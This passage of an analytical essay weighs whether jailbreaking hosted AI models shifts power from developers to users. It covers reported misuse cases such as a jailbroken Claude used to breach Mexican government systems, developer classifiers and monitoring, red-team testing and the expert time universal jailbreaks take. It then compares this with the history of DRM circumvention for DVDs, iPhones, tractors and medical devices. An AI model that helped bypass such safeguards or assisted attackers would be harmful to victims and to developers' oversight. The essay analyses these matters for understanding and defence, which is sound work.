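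This reply is strong for fraud and simple malicious code. When an easily available model can do the job, jailbreaking a better one adds little harm. EvilTokens, for example, ran its riskiest work on open-weight Llama models served by a hosting company, so stronger safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT would not have prevented that work.

The reply is much weaker for difficult attacks, and the best evidence of that is how criminals behave. The attacker in Mexico kept trying to get Claude's help after it refused, although free alternatives existed. Other criminals steal and resell paying customers' credentials for hosted models. Anthropic reports that one Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all without success. People would not go to this trouble if they thought any uncensored model would work as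 well. Some may want the stolen accounts for free computing power or as a disguise, but those motives don't explain the pursuit of an unreleased model.

Hussain agrees that much of the information is available elsewhere, but argues that a chatbot still saves its user the work of finding scattered material, adapting it and solving the problems that come up. That would help an unskilled person or a poorly equipped state more than an experienced surveillance engineer. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare ChatGPT with a web search, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

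This reply also weakens the case for jailbreaking. If an open-weight model is good enough for a criminal, it is often good enough for a hobbyist or a blocked engineer, who then has much less reason to jailbreak a hosted one.

### Who reports misuse, and what they gain

Critics can also question where the evidence comes from. A developer that stresses misuse makes its restrictions look necessary, and may persuade governments to burden competitors whose models have fewer restrictions. In its September 2026 report, for example, Anthropic covered hackers and spies but also accused Chinese rivals of copying its models, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* noted. Gambit, Cisco and Check Point sell security, so they also benefit from stressing misuse.

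The suspicion is most justified when nobody outside the company can check the claim. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that suspected Chinese state hackers had manipulated Claude into attacking about 30 targets, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. Independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic published none of the technical traces that would let others look for the same attackers. The account may still be true, but it deserves less weight than the Mexican case, where outsiders recovered the attacker's own records.

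Many reports of AI-assisted attacks rest on a single source. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, listed 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which someone stated or credibly suspected that AI was used. It graded the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 of them, but only 57 had two or more independent publishers. The tracker covers AI use in general rather than jailbreaks, and includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. Investigators learn of crimes from victims or careless criminals, but nobody has a reason to investigate a harmless jailbreak, so threat reports can't show whether harmful or harmless jailbreaks are more common.

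Academic researchers, not just companies, were already warning about misuse when Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) described a hypothetical extremist group using the most capable models for recruitment.

Developers also have a reason to play down misuse, because every successful jailbreak is a failure of their product. After the Mexican breach, OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to violate its policies. But Check Point Research describes recovered records in which the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse data from the hacked servers, then used the results to give Claude new tasks. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI meant only the requests it recognised as violations. In that case, the attacker needed a jailbreak to get Claude to break in, but not to get GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data.

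## The case that developers keep control despite jailbreaks

The third position holds that a jailbreak of a hosted model is a temporary exception, which the developer can see, study and close. The developer still decides afterwards what the model does and for whom. For example, the hacker who broke into Mexican government systems got past Claude's refusals, but Anthropic then banned the accounts. A stronger version argues that jailbreaks give developers more power, because developers learn from each one and gain a reason to watch their users more closely. Neither version applies to open-weight models, which a developer can't patch.

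This position is about control of the model and doesn't imply that control prevents harm. The ban didn't help the Mexican taxpayers, because the attacker already had their data. Someone can therefore accept the whole case about misuse and still think developers have lost very little power.

### What a developer does about a bypass

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes in unusual detail how the countermeasures fit together. The first is the model's own training. For higher-risk requests, OpenAI adds a two-stage check of the model's internal activity, like the one on Fable 5, and the system stops sending text to the user until the second stage decides. Another pair of monitors scans every conversation. A fast one flags anything about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one checks the answer against OpenAI's rules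 and blocks what they forbid. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

OpenAI can also act against a user's whole account, not just individual requests. When an account passes certain risk thresholds, the company may review it, monitor it more closely, cut off some capabilities or ban it. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter set of limits that it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. Under the stricter cyber limits, the model refuses most requests that could be used for either attack or defence. A user who keeps trying to jailbreak Astra may therefore end up with a more restricted model.

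These measures depend on records. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, advice to businesses from the research firm Forrester, notes that Anthropic requires all traffic on those models to be kept for 30 days. It also warns that safety monitoring has moved close to "potential government visibility". Customers who have never attempted a jailbreak are subject to the same retention and monitoring.

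Once a developer knows about a jailbreak, it can retrain its classifiers or the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a team that responds to new jailbreaks around the clock, and a practice of retesting old ones on each new model to make sure they still fail.

Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anybody will notice a jailbreak in time, though. In the Mexican case, an outside security company found the conversations. Developers can see jailbreaks in the sense that the evidence is on their computers, but it is unknown how often they find it before someone else does.

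### Jailbreakers as testers

Some developers also pay jailbreakers bounties for finding bypasses, as Anthropic did in the contest that Pliny stayed out of. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists bounty programmes as a safeguard because they can help a company spot attacks that are spreading online.

UK AISI staff are among the testers. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its biology safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off parts of the defences so that the testers could probe the rest separately. According to UK AISI, its work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and helped the companies fix them. For Astra, OpenAI also brought in four private firms, told them which layer had blocked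 each attempt, and asked for the full record of their attacks.

People who publish jailbreaks, as Pliny does, give developers some of the same information without a contract. A hobbyist who posts a technique to embarrass a developer may end up helping to improve its next model without pay.

This is the best evidence that jailbreaking strengthens developers, but it is weaker than it seems. Jailbreakers help a company build better safeguards than it would otherwise have had, yet a company whose model nobody could jailbreak would have even more control and wouldn't need to spend so much computing and time on defence. One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, not counting the models that did the attacking. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections,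 partly against misuse and partly against the model acting without permission.

Jailbreakers can slow a developer down and cost it money. But they may also give it a justification for identity checks, stored conversations and closer monitoring, which customers would probably resist more if nobody were misusing the models.

### One model under two names

Developers can give a capability to some users while blocking it for others. Anthropic offers two versions of the same model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference between them is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic therefore gives the organisations it approves for Mythos much of what jailbreakers try to get from Fable.

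Anthropic has widened the group with access to the less restricted version over time, but it has chosen who gets access at every stage. In June 2026, it offered Mythos 5 to a small number of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was available to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply through two verification programmes.

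The safeguards measurably affect even people with no interest in hacking. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

At OpenAI, approval makes a much bigger difference to security work. Its programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, unlocks tasks that the standard version of Astra nearly always refuses, such as demonstrating that an attacker could exploit a software flaw. These demonstrations help defenders decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of them under its standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI still restricts the people it trusts, as even the approved version fully completed only 3.5% of requests on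 a separate test of advanced cyber requests. Individual members who don't turn on extra account security go back to standard access.

OpenAI also uses the programme to deal with users who push against its limits. When its monitors flag an account, it may invite the user to apply for approval. If a security engineer who has been trying to get round a block accepts, she gets the access she wanted, but OpenAI learns who she is and what work she does. People who can't or won't identify themselves don't get this offer on the same terms, and OpenAI says it is tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and places.

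Approval weakens the case for jailbreaking models that refuse too much. It also makes people who still jailbreak look more suspicious, whether or not they deserve it. For developers, this is a better form of control than a blanket rule because it gives fewer honest users a reason to jailbreak.

### How much expert time a jailbreak takes

If developers are keeping control, jailbreaks should be getting harder to find. The best-known measurements come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which drew on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems. The report compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak of each system's safeguards against biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first system, using a technique that was already public. The testers had to invent a new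 technique for the second, which took more than seven hours.

That is a fortyfold increase, but two systems are too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas developers guard most carefully. UK AISI found much more limited progress elsewhere. Basic, publicly available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent systems. The testers also found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried, and the resulting answers were almost as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards.

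In spring 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including when the model was acting as an agent over several turns. The drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the two tests covered different subjects and cyber safeguards had generally been weaker.

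Testers had less success with the next models. *Anthropic brings Mythos to the masses with Claude Fable 5* (2026) relayed Anthropic's report that more than 1,000 hours of internal and external testing had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by its launch in June 2026. FAR.AI's testers also found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The four private firms that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task well.

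OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and the company then added protections against them. Unlike outsiders, these testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. Astra therefore had weaknesses that the private firms had not found, and the same is probably true of other models in which testers report finding none.

OpenAI also tested how well Astra resists jailbreaks without its classifiers. It refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For high-risk biology, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI generated the prompts by using other models to attack its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra had not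 simply learned to recognise attacks from models used in its training.

Most of these figures come from the developers or from testers who rely on them for access. The figures measure different things (hours, money, refusal rates), so nobody can combine them into a single trend. Still, the best-defended models seem much harder to jailbreak in 2026 than in 2024.

More capable models are not necessarily better defended. UK AISI compared how capable models were with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered most. This supports the view that developers are in control. It also suggests that jailbreaking a weakly defended model is poor evidence of user power, since users may succeed mainly because the company has put little effort into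 stopping them.

### How long a bypass lasts

It is harder to measure how long a jailbreak keeps working than how much effort it takes to find one. Neither the companies nor the government institutes seem to have published a typical lifetime for a jailbreak, and there are only individual cases to go on.

Some suggest that a jailbreak doesn't last long once the developer knows about it. By the time Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it had a new classifier against the bypass reported in June (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government had forced the model offline, so Anthropic had an unusually strong reason to hurry. OpenAI's retests are better evidence of whether repairs last. Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks produced a working attack on Astra that counted in the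 main test.

Other cases are weaker evidence that developers keep control. UK AISI's ten-minute jailbreak worked on a leading system even though it relied on a weakness that was already public. After the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the jailbreak from that test still worked in the released product.

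The known cases also leave out the jailbreaks most likely to last, since a technique that nobody reports and no monitor detects could keep working for months. But secrecy keeps a technique from reaching many people. It is therefore hard for any single technique to both last long and spread widely on a well-defended hosted model.

A jailbreak that works only briefly is enough for some purposes. The security engineer needs one answer, and a data thief may need the jailbreak to work for only a week, so a later patch doesn't undo what either of them gained. But someone who wants a model to follow her rules instead of the developer's needs the jailbreak to work every day.

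### Who can still do it

UK AISI's seven-hour figure is for an expert, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. As jailbreaking takes more effort, fewer people can do it. Those who still can are likely to be professional testers, a few gifted hobbyists such as Pliny, and well-funded criminals or governments. Many of the professionals work with the developers. If the effort keeps rising, any power jailbreaking takes from companies will go to a few skilled people rather than the many more who use chatbots for work or homework.

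Those few can also jailbreak models for other people. Pliny did it as a favour for the chemistry professor, and the sellers of EvilTokens do it for a fee. In both cases the person helped depends on the jailbreaker. A customer of a criminal service doesn't control the bypass and probably couldn't replace it if a developer closed it. The seller sets the rules for her instead of the developer, and is less accountable.

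The argument about expertise is weaker outside the best-guarded areas. UK AISI counted the hours needed to find universal jailbreaks, but an ordinary user usually wants one particular answer. The hackers whose logs Talos collected mostly just claimed to have permission. UK AISI also found that models were often much easier to jailbreak for malicious requests unrelated to biology, and that systems answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Ordinary people can therefore get around many of the lighter restrictions, and jailbreaking passes the test of reach there. But these are often the restrictions developers have put the least effort into enforcing.

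Supporters of jailbreaking can fairly reply that users may still be able to jailbreak models even though each technique eventually stops working. No leading developer claims to have built safeguards that nobody can get around. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model built with current deep-learning methods, and calls jailbreaks an "endemic issue". UK AISI's record up to December 2025 supports this view.

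The reply seems right for skilled jailbreakers. They have been able to jailbreak chatbots for as long as chatbots have existed, against the wishes of every major developer, and that ability has been more durable than any single technique could be. But they have to keep finding new bypasses, which is getting harder and puts their accounts at risk. Outside testers failed to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, which might mean that even the experts are starting to fall behind, though a few months of results on a few models can't settle that. The reply doesn't help much for everyone else, because people who can't find the next bypass themselves have only what others choose to share, for as long as it works.

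Automation could change this by making expertise less necessary. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If tools like that became cheap and easy to use, an unskilled person could do what now takes an expert several hours, and the ability might also pass the test of reach. Developers are automating their own searches for jailbreaks too, with the advantage that they can see inside the model and test a new version before anyone else can use it. Outsiders also have to send their automated attempts to the developer's computers, where each attempt leaves a record and may get the account closed.

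## What breaking digital locks won for owners of films, phones and tractors

People had been breaking manufacturers' digital locks for more than twenty years before anyone jailbroke a chatbot. Breaking a lock often gave individual owners what they wanted, and quickly, but it seldom forced a company to do anything. Most of the lasting gains came from legislators, courts and organised groups of owners, although people who had broken locks sometimes started the campaigns that led to them.

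### What Section 1201 forbids

Digital locks, also known as digital rights management or DRM, control how people can copy or use software and other copyrighted works. Examples include the encryption on a DVD and the code that ties a phone to one network. In 1998 Congress, worried about digital piracy, gave these locks legal protection in Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

Section 1201 bans circumvention, which means getting around a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work without the copyright owner's permission. Software is copyrighted, so the ban covers any machine with locked software, including a tractor. It can apply even when the person breaks no other part of copyright law. Weinberg's *Unbalanced Interests* gives the example of a professor who wants to show film clips in class. The "fair use" doctrine, which permits some uses without a licence, lets her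 copy the clips, but she may still violate Section 1201 by breaking the disc's encryption.

A separate ban forbids making or supplying products or services designed for circumvention, and anyone who does so wilfully and for profit can go to prison. EFF objects that the two bans together let a company dictate when, where and how people use things they have paid for, which goes well beyond the control copyright gave it before.

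Congress foresaw that the ban on circumvention would block some lawful uses. It wrote a few permanent exceptions into the Act, including one for security testing, and set up a procedure for granting temporary ones. Every three years, people can petition the Copyright Office for an exemption. They have to show that the ban will more likely than not hinder a lawful use during the next three years. Opponents respond, the Office holds hearings, and its head makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who has rejected only one so far.

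An exemption lasts three years. When it announced that year's exemptions, the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) noted that granting an exemption once creates no presumption in favour of granting it again, and that the Librarian has no authority to grant exemptions from the ban on tools.

This is a laborious way to get permission for something lawful. Weinberg counted 96 participants and more than 1,000 pages of submissions in the round that ended in 2024. Most of the people asking for exemptions were unpaid and came from nonprofits, universities and law school clinics. An exemption that let people with physical disabilities play video games using alternatives to a standard keyboard and mouse lapsed in that round because nobody applied to renew it. The Office also refused a new exemption for research on AI systems because the research fell outside Section 1201, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright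 Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

Weinberg found only 12 lawsuits from the three years before that in which the ban on circumvention played a meaningful part, five of them filed by one maker of design software. All 12 also included ordinary copyright claims. Weinberg wants Congress to reform or abolish the ban and takes the numbers as a sign that copyright owners hardly need it. The numbers don't measure how many people the ban deterred from breaking a lock, but they suggest that an owner who broke one at home ran little risk of a lawsuit.

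### Permission without the tool

A farmer with an exemption can legally break the lock on his own tractor's software, but he almost certainly can't write the program that does it. If a company sells him one, it may be breaking the ban on such tools, because the exemption protects only him. A careful company won't take that risk, so he has no practical way to use the exemption.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on exemptions, has complained about this for years. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) argued that most people need help to use an exemption, which otherwise risks becoming "a de facto nullity". It doubted that the Copyright Office had the power to solve the problem.

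In 2018 the Office recommended dropping the requirement that the authorised owner of a vehicle or device do the circumventing in person. It reasoned that some kinds of help might not count as a prohibited service, though no court had ruled on the question. A mechanic sued by a manufacturer for breaking a lock during a repair can therefore make that argument, but it is much weaker for somebody who wants to sell a lock-breaking program to thousands of farmers.

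Hobbyists gave away programs for jailbreaking iPhones for years despite the ban on tools, and Apple doesn't appear to have sued the makers of the main ones. The ban probably matters most to established businesses, which have something to lose and which ordinary owners would trust as suppliers. Skilled owners can manage without them, but everyone else has to rely on a stranger's free download or a cracked program from a forum, with nobody to call if it damages the machine.

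### Copied films

Bypass succeeded most completely with films. A small program called DeCSS, released in 1999, could decrypt ordinary DVDs. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting it and won under the ban on bypass tools, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2001. By then copies of the program were all over the internet. The studios couldn't change the encryption without making existing DVD players useless, so the lock stayed broken. Other people built decryption into free programs that anyone could use, and whoever copied a disc could keep the copy for good.

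Congress had feared this too. One person who decrypts a film can put a perfect copy online for everybody, so the harm to the studios doesn't depend on how many people learn to break the lock. The studios probably overstated their losses, since many people who download a film for free would never have paid for it. But the objection was sound, and owners who only wanted a backup used the same program as pirates.

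Owners gained very little influence over the rules. Anyone willing to ignore the law could copy a whole film in an evening, but Weinberg's history of the exemptions shows how slowly permission came even for short clips. The Copyright Office recommended no exemption for films on DVD in 2000 or 2003. In 2006 it backed one for compiling clips from a college library's collection for use in class. Documentary makers had to wait until 2010 for an exemption that let them use clips in new films. Keeping and widening that exemption between 2010 and 2021 took more than 1,200 pages of comments from over 70 organisations, companies and individuals, whom the film industry's trade groups repeatedly opposed.

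The studios kept locking their films, and much of their business moved to streaming. Subscribers have no disc to decrypt, and they lose access to a film when the service removes it. People still copy streamed films, but streaming is convenient, so viewers have less reason to.

The major record companies, by contrast, had all agreed by 2009 to let Apple sell their songs without DRM. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, had urged them to do so in an open letter in February 2007. He argued that DRM had never worked to stop piracy, and pointed out that the companies still sold most of their music on CDs without locks. This is probably the closest users have come to defeating a form of DRM just by evading it. But the record companies also had a commercial motive. Apple's locks tied customers to the iPod, and selling unlocked songs let the companies supply Apple's competitors.

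### Jailbroken iPhones

When Apple began selling the iPhone in June 2007, American buyers could use it only on AT&T's network and couldn't install programs from other companies. Within weeks, hackers had found ways to install their own. In August, 17-year-old George Hotz showed an iPhone he had got working on another network. Apple's software update the next month left many of the altered phones unusable, which showed how much control a manufacturer keeps over a device it can still update.

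The programmer Jay Freeman released Cydia, an app store for jailbroken phones, in February 2008. Apple opened its own App Store that July. Jailbreakers had shown that people wanted other companies' programs on their phones, which may have helped change Apple's mind. But Apple also had obvious commercial reasons to open a store, and it never credited the jailbreakers.

Freeman estimated in 2009 that Cydia was on about four million devices, roughly a tenth of the iPhones and iPod Touches Apple had sold. That suggests jailbreaking spread further among ordinary owners than one would expect of something Apple opposed. Owners didn't need to understand how it worked, because skilled people had built tools that did it for them. In August 2010 an owner could jailbreak an iPhone just by visiting a website.

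Apple fixed the flaw behind that website in less than two weeks. With each new version of its software, jailbreakers looked for new flaws and Apple fixed them, and owners often had to choose between keeping their jailbreak and installing the update. Each technique eventually stopped working on updated phones, but new ones kept jailbreaking possible for years. When a jailbreak for the latest software came out in February 2013 after a long wait, people used it on nearly seven million devices in four days.

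People were already jailbreaking smartphones when the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for it in July 2010, at EFF's request. Apple had opposed the exemption, arguing that jailbreaking infringed its copyright and that altered phones could be used to attack the mobile network and perhaps knock out transmission towers. There are no well-known cases of such an attack.

Apple's more ordinary warnings were better founded. In 2009 a worm spread between jailbroken iPhones whose owners had installed a remote access program and never changed its default password. In 2015 malware on jailbroken devices stole the login details of more than 225,000 Apple accounts. Most of the security risk fell on people who had chosen to take it. Some jailbreakers also installed pirated apps, which took money from Apple and from small developers who had not chosen to take any risk.

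The exemption removed a legal doubt but didn't make jailbreaking easier. Apple could still refuse warranty repairs and patch the next security hole as quickly as before, and it had no duty to help users install software. Later rounds extended the exemption, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists tablets, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers as well as phones. In the 2021 round, nobody opposed renewing the jailbreaking exemptions then in force. Manufacturers may have stopped objecting partly because so few people were still jailbreaking their devices.

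### What Apple took from the jailbreakers

Several features that are now standard on iPhones were available on jailbroken phones first. Jailbreakers could copy and paste text before Apple allowed it in 2009, put a picture behind their icons before 2010, and reach common settings quickly well before Apple introduced Control Center in 2013. In 2010 Apple rejected an app by a British student, Greg Hughes, that synchronised an iPhone with a computer over Wi-Fi. Hughes sold it to jailbreakers through Cydia instead, and a year later Apple announced the same feature under almost the same name. Apple also hired some of the jailbreakers.

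This gave jailbreakers some influence over the iPhone, and every iPhone owner benefited, including the nine in ten who had never jailbroken a phone. But Apple chose which ideas to adopt, taking features that made its phones more attractive and leaving out those that threatened its control, such as installing apps from anywhere. It would probably have added most of the features eventually, since many were fairly obvious and rival phones already had some of them.

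Each feature that Apple adopted gave people one less reason to jailbreak. Better security also made jailbreaks harder to find. In 2015 Zerodium, a company that bought software flaws and resold them to government agencies and other customers, offered a million dollars for a way into Apple's latest system. Anyone who had one now had a strong reason not to publish it. Freeman stopped taking payments through Cydia in December 2018 and said the store was losing money.

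In March 2024, Apple eventually had to allow other app stores in the European Union, but that was because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large technology platforms. An iPhone owner in France can now install a rival store without breaking a lock, and Apple can't remove that option in its next update. In most other countries, Apple still decides whether iPhone owners can install other app stores.

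### How phone unlocking became illegal and legal again

Unlocking a phone so that it works on another network is different from jailbreaking it. An exemption had covered unlocking since 2006, but in October 2012 the Librarian declined to continue it for newly bought phones, largely because carriers already sold plenty of unlocked ones. From late January 2013, a customer who unlocked a new phone without the carrier's permission broke the law, even if she had finished paying for it.

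Many people who had never thought about copyright law found this absurd. Sina Khanifar, who had run a small phone-unlocking business as a student until Motorola threatened him with legal action, started a petition to the White House that more than 114,000 people signed. The Obama administration backed unlocking in March 2013, and the big carriers agreed to a voluntary code that December. Congress then restored the exemption in a law that President Obama signed in August 2014. The law also let owners have somebody else unlock their phones, which partly solved the problem of owners being allowed to break a lock but not to get help doing it.

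The old unlocking techniques worked as well in 2013 as they had in 2012, but owners had lost the legal right to use them. They got it back because the rule was unpopular and easy to explain, and it affected many voters.

But the law restored only a temporary exemption, which still comes up for renewal every three years, and carriers could go on locking phones. In the 2021 round, the Institute of Scrap Recycling Industries told the Copyright Office that its members still received donated phones they couldn't reuse on other networks without unlocking them.

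### Farmers and John Deere

A modern tractor has software in its engine and most of its other systems. When a part fails, a mechanic may need a computer program to diagnose the fault, and sometimes a new part won't work until a technician has used the program to authorise it. Deere & Company, which makes John Deere tractors, gave the full version of its program to authorised dealers but not to farmers or independent mechanics. A farmer who has to wait several days for a dealer during harvest can lose part of the crop.

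By 2017 some American farmers were using cracked copies of Deere's software, many of them from eastern Europe, which they found on invitation-only forums. The farmers mostly wanted to get a machine running again, and the cracked software was good enough for that, but it was only a stopgap. A farmer had to know where to find it and trust that it wouldn't damage a machine worth several hundred thousand dollars. In 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed that he could take full control of a Deere tractor's display computer, using a method that involved soldering.

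An exemption for repairing vehicles, including tractors, had existed since 2015. It reduced these farmers' legal risk but did not get them any software. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that quotes the Office's notice at length, reports that the Office has said it will support renewing the exemption in 2027 despite carmakers' concerns.

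Critics of the exemption had good reason to worry about emissions, because the same access that lets a farmer clear a fault code can also let him switch off pollution controls, which pollutes the air for people downwind. The Environmental Protection Agency opposed the 2015 exemption partly for this reason. In 2020 it estimated that owners had removed the emissions controls from more than half a million diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. They did so despite Section 1201 and the much more specific ban in the Clean Air Act, which shows that the copyright ban did little to prevent the harm.

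Farmers needed Deere to hand over the tools, which an exemption can't make a company do. A right-to-repair law can, because it requires manufacturers to give owners and independent shops the parts, tools and information they need for repairs, usually on fair terms. Massachusetts passed the first such law for cars in 2012, after a campaign in which independent garages and parts shops played a large part. Carmakers then agreed to follow similar rules nationwide. Colorado passed the first one for farm equipment in 2023. Several other states, including New York, Minnesota, California and Oregon, have passed laws on consumer electronics.

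Manufacturers have sometimes offered access voluntarily to avoid laws like these. In January 2023 Deere signed an agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation, promising farmers and independent shops better access to its tools. In return, the federation agreed not to support right-to-repair legislation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) still sued Deere two years later, so it evidently didn't think the agreement had solved the problem.

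### Two settlements in 2026

Deere settled two cases in 2026, the first of which was a class action by farmers. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, a blog post that collects press reports, quotes The Drive's account of the terms. Without admitting wrongdoing, Deere agreed in April to pay $99 million to people who had paid its authorised dealers for large equipment repairs since January 2018. According to a court document, they would recover 26% to 53% of what they had been overcharged, compared with the 5% to 15% typical of such cases. Deere also agreed to provide, for ten years, the digital tools for maintaining, diagnosing and repairing its machines.

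The money went to farmers who had put up with the lock and paid dealers for repairs. A farmer who had used cracked software to avoid the dealer got his tractor back sooner, but he had no overcharge to recover for that repair. The lawyers who could bargain for the tools also represented the farmers who had paid.

The other settlement, in July, was with the FTC and the attorneys general of Arizona, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin. Their antitrust suit accused Deere of illegally restricting who could repair its equipment. ABC News' *John Deere owners will get right to repair their own equipment* (2026) reported that the proposed order would require Deere to make its diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent shops, and bar its dealers from retaliating against customers who use them. Deere would also pay the states $1 million towards their costs and face ten years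 of oversight. The company had called the lawsuit baseless, and argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because it doesn't carry them out itself. It welcomed the settlement as good for customers.

The EFF blog post *Farmers Are Getting Control Of Their Equipment Back* (Liu and Trendacosta, 2026) called the result a major win and pointed out that it also covers future updates. This is a big advantage over cracked software, which a manufacturer can make obsolete by changing its system. But *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reported that the deal had raised questions about why the Trump administration chose not to go to trial.

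So far, few farmers seem to be using Deere's repair service. It had about a thousand daily users after a year, according to a Wired article that Tsai quotes, while the United States has around 1.8 million farms. That comparison understates the service's popularity, because many farms have no recent Deere machine and nobody needs to diagnose a tractor every day. But Wired also found that Deere was struggling to make customers aware of the service.

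The service has limits too. If a machine develops a fault Deere hasn't seen before, the farmer has to wait while the company verifies the problem and adds the information. Many farmers would rather find the cause themselves without Deere's software. Tsai says the service "sounds like a subscription service to access limited documentation". Wired described it in September, after both settlements, so it is too early to say how much the tools will improve under the FTC's order. Deere still writes the software, but it now has to answer to a court and regulators if it withholds too much.

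### The medical device ruling

Hospitals often hire independent companies to repair machines such as MRI scanners, and these companies run into digital locks too. According to Gayed, one of them, Trimedx, told the Copyright Office that it couldn't get the software keys it needed for a repair. The choice was to pay the manufacturer's inflated price or leave the device out of use.

In 2021 the Librarian granted an exemption for repairing medical devices, and renewed it in 2024. Two manufacturers' associations sued, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exemption on 1 September 2026. Law.co's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026) reproduces the decision in full.

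The manufacturers argued that they had created repair software for repairing machines, so a competitor who used it for that purpose was doing nothing new with it and was taking their customers. The court thought the evidence was against them. The software existed to run the device, and independent companies used it as a tool to fix broken machines. They charged for their labour and expertise, didn't sell the software and weren't allowed to keep copies for use on other devices. They did take repair work from the manufacturers, but the court held that copyright doesn't protect against that kind of loss.

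That last point matters well beyond hospitals because it separates the piracy objection from the commercial one. Copying a film may replace a sale, while repairing a scanner replaces only a service call.

Still, the court ruled only on whether the Librarian had made a reasonable decision on the evidence available, not on whether any particular repair infringed copyright. The manufacturers had offered no evidence that repair software was a separate product with its own market, and one of the associations had told the Copyright Office that the software had no market apart from the devices.

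They soon tried to fill the gap. Comments on renewing the exemption were due four weeks after the ruling, and Gayed reports that AdvaMed, one of the associations that had lost, submitted sworn declarations from device executives. AdvaMed argued that the software for servicing a device and the software for operating it are different works behind different locks, and that manufacturers license the servicing software separately. Philips also objected, as did trade groups for films, music and video games, which may have been more worried about the precedent than about scanners.

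It was enough to change the procedure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Office will recommend renewing every existing exemption except this one, which supporters must argue for again from the beginning. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and the last in March 2027. The current exemption runs until October 2027, so independent companies have lost nothing yet. They won in court in September, but were defending the same permission again by the end of October.

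The manufacturers' other main objection is safety, which deserves more weight here than it did with phones. A badly repaired scanner or surgical robot could injure a patient who had no say in who repaired it. NEMA (2024), the electrical manufacturers' association, described the independent companies as "unauthorized and unregulated" and argued that letting manufacturers repair their own products is essential to patient safety. The US Food and Drug Administration examined the question in 2018 and found too little evidence to conclude that there was a widespread public health problem. It also said that many independent companies did good work. Patients can also suffer if a hospital has to wait for the manufacturer to fix a broken scanner.

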